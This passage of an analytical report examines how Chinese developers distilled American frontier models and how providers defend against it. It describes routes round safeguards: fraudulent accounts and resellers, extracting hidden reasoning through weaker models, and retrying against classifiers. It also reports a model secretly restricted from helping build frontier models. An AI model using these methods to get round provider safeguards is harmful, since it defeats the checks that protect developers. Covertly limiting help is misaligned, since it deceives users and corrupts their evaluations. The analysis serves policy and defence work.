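Since these savings depend on the test, Ho looked for cases in which a model kept about 95% of its performance across many subjects. One is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. The other is OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56%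 of the time.

Ho calls the evidence patchy, with good reason. Distillation reduced the tokens needed for Olmo 3 and the weights needed for the mini models, but it isn't clear how much total compute either reduction saves. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models. The mini models are well behind on some tests, so the answer depends on which tests one counts. OpenAI also had complete access to its own teacher models, whereas a rival gets only what the API returns and so might save less.

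Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that researchers cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to six each year. At that rate, a fourfold saving from distillation would be worth about nine to fifteen months of progress. That is a large benefit, but a rival gets it only after the teacher is available to copy, and still has to do the rest of the training.

### Where distilled models fall short

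Small students fall short partly because they have less room to store what they learn. Between the largest and smallest Qwen students, scores dropped by 10 points on MATH-500, 28 on GPQA Diamond and 44 on AIME, so an easy test can hide most of the loss. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of skills. Size isn't the only factor, though, since DeepSeek's Llama student with 70 billion weights scored slightly lower on AIME than the Qwen student with 32 billion.

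Distillation transfers facts less well than methods. A student can reuse a technique such as checking an equation by substitution in thousands of problems, but knowing one river's length doesn't help it with another's. The student can learn a fact from the teacher only if the fact comes up in the teacher's outputs. Ho notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall, even though OpenAI could give them as much of the teacher's output as it liked.

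Distilled models can also look more broadly capable than they are, because the people choosing the prompts tend to pick ones that resemble well-known tests. Kimi K3 may be an example. It averaged 32.2% on a benchmark for exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws. The British and American government institutes that ran the test had switched off the American models' safeguards.

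The Decoder suggests that K3 had few examples of exploits to learn from because Moonshot trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, which blocks advanced hacking requests. This would explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly here. But the institutes didn't draw that conclusion, and a model that is some months behind would also struggle most on the hardest tasks. If Nathan Lambert is right that distillation contributed little to K3, the gap needs another explanation.

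A company that uses distillation still has to do its own reinforcement learning, and Ho notes that this also requires software environments in which models can practise. So distillation most helps a rival that already has a strong base model and plenty of chips. A group with neither can download Qwen and improve it cheaply, but will probably end up with a small model that is good at whatever it copied.

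### The missing experiment at frontier scale

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic tested its defences against distillation by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its production traffic and testing them on coding, cyberattacks and biology. It counts distillation as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement on such tests. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyberattacks, so there must have been gains without them. This suggests that distillation can transfer skills well beyond school maths.

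No known public experiment has trained a frontier-scale model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without, and given both versions the same full course of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion weights did not give both versions that training. The comparison by Javaheri and colleagues did, but it went no higher than 3 billion weights.

Extrapolating from these results is risky because scale has opposing effects. A larger student model can learn more from a strong teacher. But a company close to the frontier has less left to learn from that teacher, and with enough reinforcement learning it might find most of the same skills by itself. Distillation would then save the company some time and money but leave its final model much the same.

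## The campaigns to distil American models and the dispute over their effect

Since February 2026, American AI companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission. They have published substantial evidence that the developers collected the American models' outputs, but much less about how much those outputs improved the developers' own models.

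### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. As evidence, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised their requests by sending them through third-party routing services, according to Just Security.

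Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

Anthropic traced the traffic through IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their systems. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly strong evidence about who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic has an interest as a competitor and as a supporter of limits on chip exports to China.

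MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival can therefore start copying a new model within a day of its release, though finishing takes much longer.

On 10 June, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign, generating 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lawfare reports that Anthropic also warned that Chinese companies could sooner match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hasn't released to the general public.

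Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accused three more companies, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, bringing the total to seven. The table gives Anthropic's counts from all three disclosures.

| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges | Period | What the company wanted or did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | not given | Reasoning, grading, and answers to political questions that would pass censorship |
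| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | not given | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | not given | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba | June | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | Reasoning for agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba | September | over 151 million | May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
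| Moonshot | September | over 23 million | May to July | Reasoning traces, partly from relayed customer requests |
| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning traces, partly from relayed customer requests |
| Zhipu | September | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Mostly cleaning text it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | September | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Rerunning its own users' sessions through Claude |

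The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals would count some exchanges twice. The totals also mix different uses. In one ten-day period, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if its own Kimi model had written them. It saved at least some of these replies for training. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at the time may have been testing Claude without knowing it. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-development software, which could speed up its research even if it never trained on Claude's answers.

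The counts also leave out any traffic that Anthropic failed to detect and any transcripts that companies bought. SenseTime, for instance, bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded from other people's use of Claude. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up its own reselling service, through a shell company, to gather similar material.

In September Anthropic also reported that Alibaba had turned Claude's reasoning into training examples and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could presumably see part of that process. But Anthropic published no estimate of how much worse any of these models would have been without Claude's outputs.

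### The US government's case

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused foreign entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In a passage quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), however, he wrote that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models as defences improve.

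Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took a stronger line in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the smaller developer StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said the scale and sophistication of the campaigns showed that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

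The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but the reason they give is weak. The scale of a campaign shows how much a company collected, but not how good its models would have been otherwise.

Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. These models may have helped with later versions, but they can't have contributed to the original R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an account.

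The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot must have added any such data late in training, presumably during post-training. Anthropic names only its Opus models in its own description of Moonshot's campaign.

### Ordinary use and the Chinese replies

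Chinese researchers often distil American models openly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents Reuters' findings from a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

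Reuters also found companies that build software to automate distillation and specialist workers who prepare the data. The Chinese government encourages the practice because it makes AI cheaper for manufacturers, though its documents contain no instruction to use American models. Distillation is therefore a normal industrial technique in China, but most of these projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes and have little to do with frontier models.

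Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Nathan Lambert responded to Anthropic's February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He recalls that American academics and open-model developers used to worry about such terms too. The worry faded in 2024, and no company took action against the smaller developers.

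The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Chinese regulators were more conciliatory when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

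Distillation is standard practice, as its defenders say, and American developers routinely distil their own models. But this doesn't address the developers' complaint that Chinese companies got access through fraudulent accounts and used the outputs to build competing models.

### What 13 million exchanges could improve

Anthropic counts exchanges rather than the tokens a student model trains on. Epoch AI assumed that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, each containing about 10,000 tokens, which gives 100 billion tokens. Anthropic's figure of 13 million exchanges would give 130 billion, about 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used to turn its base model into R1. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot combined.

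That would be a great deal of data for post-training. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and thinks a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. But 130 billion tokens is less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so MiniMax couldn't have built its base model from Claude's outputs. It could have used them to teach an existing base model to write code and use tools, which Anthropic says was MiniMax's aim. Lambert considered Claude especially useful for this in February 2026 because no other model was quite as good an all-round agent.

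The amount of usable text may be much smaller than these estimates suggest. When a model works as an agent, the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a coding session has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. The 20 exchanges total 210,000 tokens, or about 10,500 each, but the finished transcript has only 20,000. If all of MiniMax's traffic looked like this, its 130 billion tokens would contain about 12 billion tokens of distinct text, still nearly three times R1's training set.

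The number of exchanges probably didn't limit MiniMax. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Lambert warns that a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model worse for no obvious reason, so a company has to experiment before it can use them well.

By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's much smaller February total of 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, obscures how small DeepSeek's share was by dividing the three companies' total equally. It concludes that even a third of the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion, roughly 8 to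 21 times the 6.4 billion that CNAS gives for R1, but DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than R1's dataset. By July, though, DeepSeek was generating more than 12 million exchanges in two weeks, so Lambert's judgement about its earlier traffic is now of little use in assessing the effect of its distillation.

Some of the benefit may have been computing power rather than knowledge. A Chinese company short of chips can pay for Claude to generate or clean its data, which uses American chips and leaves its own free for training. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone, and says the Olmo 3 team also relied on outside computing resources to generate data. If computing power is the main attraction, a company that lost access to Claude could do much of the same work with an open-weight model, but would need more chips of its own.

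### Did distillation narrow the gap?

Anthropic said in February that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The US official who spoke to Reuters about Chengdu said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert didn't consider it a crucial factor in what Chinese companies achieve in post-training, and said they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning. None of them offered a measurement of distillation's effect, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) says the official disclosures didn't either.

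CNAS gives the best argument that the effect is large. It reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it weren't helping them. CNAS adds that China has fewer firms selling expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, so its developers may get from American models what American developers buy from contractors. It also cites a Fudan University researcher's call for Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts".

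The companies surely think distillation is worth what they pay for it, but they don't pay much. Even at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $5.2 million. CNAS itself estimates that a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company might reasonably spend $5 million and accept some legal and political risk to gain a modest improvement or save a few weeks.

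The timing doesn't fit the strongest claims very well. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another Washington think tank, charts the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap between them, read from the chart, was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing happened before the campaigns had been running for long, and the gap grew in 2025 while, by the agencies' account, they were under way.

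This doesn't prove that distillation was useless. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing. Without distillation, the gap might have grown to 15 points in 2025 instead of 9, or it might still have been 9. The chart would look the same in either case, and SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation.

The Chinese models' strengths and weaknesses don't settle the question either. CNAS notes that these models come closer to American ones in science, maths and programming than on tests of abstract reasoning. Distillation could explain this, since technical skills may be easier to extract. But a company with limited chips might also concentrate on those skills because customers pay for them.

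Researchers have also looked for signs of distillation by comparing which words and phrases American and Chinese models use unusually often. One interpretation of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. At best, the method can detect that one model was trained on text another produced. The 2023 imitation study found that a model can pick up another's style without its skill, so a strong resemblance may be weak evidence of similar capability.

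Outside researchers cannot measure how much distillation helped a Chinese company by training its model with and without the distilled data. According to CNAS, the base model and the company's own data are private, the distilled data is scattered across American providers' systems, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if someone ran the experiment, the result would apply to only one company. Once one developer has distilled Claude, other Chinese developers can distil that developer's model, so a company that has never sent Claude a request may still benefit.

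The agencies' phrase "critical core" seems too strong given the published evidence. The companies did their own pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the gap narrowed fastest early on. Distillation probably helped with coding and tool use, where the companies concentrated their requests. It may have helped more in mid-2026 than when Lambert first wrote, because the reported traffic had grown so much, though some of that growth may reflect better detection.

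Cutting a company off from American models and watching its progress could show more clearly how much distillation helps, but so far the companies have found substitutes. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards interfered. It switched to another American company's best model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers.

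## Defences against distillation and how well they hold

Since the summer of 2026, the companies that sell access to closed models have worked much harder to keep distillers from getting anything useful. But an output good enough to pay for is usually good training data too. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks a model for a proof. A distiller might send the same request, and an answer with steps left out would be less useful to both. Most defences therefore only make distillation slower or more expensive, and they also hurt honest customers.

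### Checking accounts and watching traffic

Identity checks make each fake account harder to set up, and rate limits reduce how much a distiller can collect through it. But distillers need few exchanges from each account. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. A programmer who uses Claude as an agent could send that many requests in a few days, so a limit low enough to stop the distillers would have driven away many real customers.

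Distillers also replace banned accounts quickly. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Identity checks don't help when an intermediary records real users' conversations and sells them, as SenseTime's suppliers did.

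Providers also look for patterns across accounts, because one request rarely reveals a distiller but thousands of accounts sending similar prompts through the same infrastructure might. In September, Javaheri and colleagues judged that such detection probably worked only after the fact. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign whose earliest activity dated from the first week of July, so the operators may have had weeks to collect data. Anthropic seems to have become faster. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting to distil.

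A provider that blocks distillers also loses sales. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, a trillion tokens would bring in $40 million, though input tokens and cheaper models bring in less. A provider that doesn't block distillers keeps that money, which is one reason Anthropic has publicly urged its competitors to adopt similar defences.

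### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 to test how well summarising a model's reasoning protects against distillation. A student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. One trained on summaries scored 71.8%, about nine-tenths as much. How much of the benefit of distillation the second student lost depends on how well it could program before training.

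A rival with enough chips may be able to make up this loss. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand a teacher's summaries into full-length reasoning, then trained a 3-billion-weight Llama on the result. It did worse at maths than a student trained on the teacher's real traces, but the gap essentially disappeared after both went through the same reinforcement learning. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The expanded reasoning only has to give the student some correct answers for reinforcement learning to build on, even if it differs from what the teacher wrote.

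OpenAI got a different result in its tests on coding and defensive security, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Students trained on exact traces still did better after light reinforcement learning than students trained on summaries. More reinforcement learning might have closed the gap. Summaries may also leave out more of what matters in a long programming task than in a maths problem.

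Hidden reasoning can also leak. Some APIs send the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's software returns with the next request so the model can continue its work. Panfilov and colleagues showed in 2026 that a weaker model from the same company could be made to reveal the copy's contents. Anthropic has since stopped its older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI now discards the reasoning if a customer changes what came before it. Both companies also use classifiers, programs that scan for attempts to extract reasoning and block them.

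In OpenAI's own tests, 54.0% of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, and 0.2% did against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

Distillers can automate retries, so a defence that lets only 0.2% of attempts succeed works mainly by making each success expensive. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, the price of 2,500 output tokens, and a distiller wants 800,000 traces, about as many samples as DeepSeek used for R1. The distiller would pay roughly $150,000 at a 54% success rate, which takes about two attempts per trace, and $40 million at 0.2%, which takes 500. These figures assume that the provider charges for failed attempts, as Anthropic has done since 24 September for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, and that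 nobody finds a new trick that works every time.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The estimate can't include distillers that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Even a 99% cut might leave a large campaign with useful data. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and 1% of that is 1.5 million. If a working session takes 20 exchanges, that is 75,000 session transcripts, more than seven times the 10,000 or so that Anthropic considers enough for a real improvement. At 20,000 tokens each, though, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. So the cut may do a lot to prevent broad copying but much less to protect a single narrow skill.

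These protections have drawbacks for honest customers too. O'Shei objects that customers are charged for reasoning they can't read, and that this reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Anthropic warns that developers may have to adjust software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten a long one. Its classifiers wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, but a company that sends a million a month could still have several hundred blocked and be charged for them.

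### Altering the outputs

Providers can also try to return outputs that help the customer but are less useful for training a student model. Jiang tested nine such defences, using a 14-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher and a 7-billion-weight one as the student. The defences reworded the answers, replaced some with plausible wrong ones, cut them short or removed the working. The table shows the strongest versions of rewording and replacement, and both length limits. The last column shows the average fall in the teacher's scores, which indicates what an honest customer would lose.

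| Defence | Student, maths (%) | Student, programming (%) | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Loss to honest customers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0 |
| 30% of answers made wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8 |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6 |
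| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1 |

The small differences are probably noise, since the programming test has only 164 problems. Rewording seems to be the worst defence for the provider, because it introduced errors into the teacher's code without making the student worse overall. Wrong answers did little harm to the student even though Jiang's distiller trained on everything it received. A real distiller would check maths and code and discard the mistakes.

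Removing the working was the only defence that had a large effect, but it also cut the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang describes removing the working after the teacher had finished, which shouldn't turn right answers into wrong ones, so the procedure may have removed many answers too. If so, the missing answers also explain part of the fall in the student's score. Commercial providers that hide a separate reasoning trace can still deliver the answer intact.

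Jiang's conclusion that most of these defences fail may also be too strong. The study compares distilled students with one another, and the student was already a capable chat model. If it could already solve 64% of the maths problems, distillation would have added only about four points, and the 512-token limit would have removed nearly all of that gain, even though the limit looks weak in the table.

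In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, in which the provider's software raises the probability of tokens that it predicts will make a student model worse. It makes these predictions using a small model as a stand-in for the student. In the original tests, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20% lowered the student's by about 40%. Those tests assumed that the distiller sends each prompt once and trains on the unfiltered responses.

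Libon and colleagues argue that a result like this means little unless the test specifies what the distiller can do. They define a distiller by how many different prompts it has, how many requests it can send, and which API features it uses. They fixed the prompts at 5,231 primary-school maths problems and varied the rest. Just cleaning up the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest of the five settings tested. Letting the distiller supply the first word of each answer, which some APIs allow, added about five percentage points.

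They also suggest a fair way to choose Q. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest customers to ask again when an answer is wrong, so the test should allow the distiller at least as many requests as an honest customer would need:

Q = D × (average number of tries needed for a correct answer)

If the teacher gets each problem right 70% of the time, an honest customer needs about 1.4 tries per problem on average, so 5,231 problems take about 7,500 requests. With the request limit set this way, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings. A provider that spoils its answers more has to allow every customer more requests, because honest customers need more tries to get a correct answer.

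Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defence against a distiller who adds reinforcement learning, using three strengths that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Before reinforcement learning, training on the altered text had made the student worse. Afterwards, the students trained on the two milder versions nearly matched one trained on clean text, and did better than one given reinforcement learning alone. The strongest version still hurt the student, but few customers would pay for a teacher that inaccurate. The student had only half a billion weights, but the same could happen at larger scale, because reinforcement learning gives a model a chance to correct what it learned badly.

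Providers have altered outputs in practice. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that its API could secretly add fake tools to a session. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in the documentation that it was limiting how well the model helped with building frontier models. Willison (2026) highlighted a complaint that users would never know when this happened. Researchers objected that the hidden limits could corrupt their evaluations of the model. Anthropic apologised and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model instead.

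### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that readers don't notice but the provider can detect. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 16. If 600 do, the text almost certainly carries the watermark. A student model trained on enough of this text may learn a weaker form of the same preference, which the provider could look for in the student's output.

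Watermarks barely affect honest customers, since the answers stay about as good. But they don't stop anyone from distilling, and Javaheri and colleagues note that such patterns often break when somebody rephrases the text. A distiller that rewrites its data before training might remove the watermark, and Jiang's results suggest that rewording would barely reduce what the student model learns. Watermarks are therefore most useful against careless distillers. They could also help settle disputes in which the evidence is now mostly in the provider's private logs, although an outsider checking the result would need the secret key or have to trust whoever held it.

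### Releasing late, or to fewer customers

Distillers can't start until they can query a model, though they may then start within a day, as MiniMax did. Suppose a rival takes four months to turn access into a finished model. If the developer holds its model back for three months, the rival catches up seven months after the model was ready, instead of four.

The rival's model still arrives four months after customers can buy the original. The extra three months help the developer if it uses the model for its own research, and help the public if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. But the developer gives up three months of sales, and if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, distillers can copy that one.

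Selling only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, keeps most of this protection while letting some people use the model. Attackers can't open thousands of fake accounts when the customer list is short, and the provider can watch each customer closely. But one careless customer could still let outsiders in, and everyone not on the list loses access, including researchers and small companies with good uses for the model.

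A provider can also restrict particular subjects, as Anthropic did with the safeguards that deterred Zhipu from copying Fable's hacking skills. Javaheri and colleagues consider this trade-off sensible in cybersecurity, although they expect general defences applied to individual answers to fail. Restricting ordinary programming wouldn't work, because it is much of what customers pay for.

### Signs of an effect

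The best public evidence that these defences slow anyone down concerns Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. The company missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said new American restrictions on computing power could push the launch into early 2027 or later.

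This is one anonymous account, and large training runs are often late for other reasons. It also doesn't include an estimate of how much of the delay the safeguards caused. Zhipu meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If the account is right, the defences delay a capable company by perhaps a few weeks to a few months, which is useful but far from shutting it out.

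### Laws and sanctions

Terms of use let a provider close a distiller's account, but taking the distiller to court is much harder. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) explains why existing American law suits these cases poorly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, but prosecutors struggle to reach people overseas. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company would have to prove that its outputs gave the rival model its abilities, and nobody has yet managed to measure that contribution from outside.

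In April 2026, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy declared foreign distillation campaigns a national-security threat in memorandum NSTM-4. The government considers two existing laws inadequate against extraction on this scale, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The memorandum only set out a position, so penalties would have to come from new legislation or existing sanctions powers.

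The main proposal, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a public list of distillers and use export controls and sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection by late July. Huxiu reported that the whole House had passed it, but 何's later account mentions only the committee. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the federal government to pass the bill, which doesn't appear to have become law by early December.

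The US government could already act through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. A panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had not listed any developer of open-weight models over distillation.

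Congress is considering several other measures. One would have NIST, the federal standards agency, advise companies on their defences (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Another would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models. The Senate's draft defence budget would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department and extend it to models substantially derived from the banned ones, including by distillation. Chinese developers would lose some customers under these bans, but distillation would be no harder.

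The strongest measure in force concerns chips. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The rule also affects distillation, because a distiller needs chips to train its student model. But it gives a company short of chips more reason to generate its training data with an American model.

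Critics of strict enforcement worry about its effect on lawful research. They say the Act relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time, and that it requires too little evidence before the government puts a company on the public list. An academic who trains a small model on a few thousand answers might break the same terms as a company running thousands of fake accounts. Technical defences can also hinder lawful research. Muennighoff and colleagues were able to train a model on 1,000 Gemini reasoning traces because Google's API still returned them at the time.

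The critics' own proposal addresses much of this objection. They would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence in each case, and explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. Such a law would still cover most of the campaigns American companies have described, because those relied on fraudulent accounts. It might miss companies that buy recorded conversations from others.

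Another objection is that no American law can stop a determined state, which can use front companies, foreign resellers or somebody else's distilled model. Supporters reply that they are trying to gain time, and Hansen argues that the Act would give American developers longer to make their models safe. Sanctions can also matter to companies like Alibaba and Moonshot, which want foreign chips and customers. They would matter much less to a military laboratory that wanted one narrow skill, because it could learn that skill from a few thousand outputs and would have no foreign sales to lose.

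## How long independent replication takes

A company that got nothing from distillation could still build an equivalent model through its own research. Since 2020, rivals have taken from a few weeks to about two years to match a leading model. The quickest were rich competitors that had probably already been working on the same idea. Some of the slowest were not trying to match the model for most of that time.

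### How the knowledge gets out

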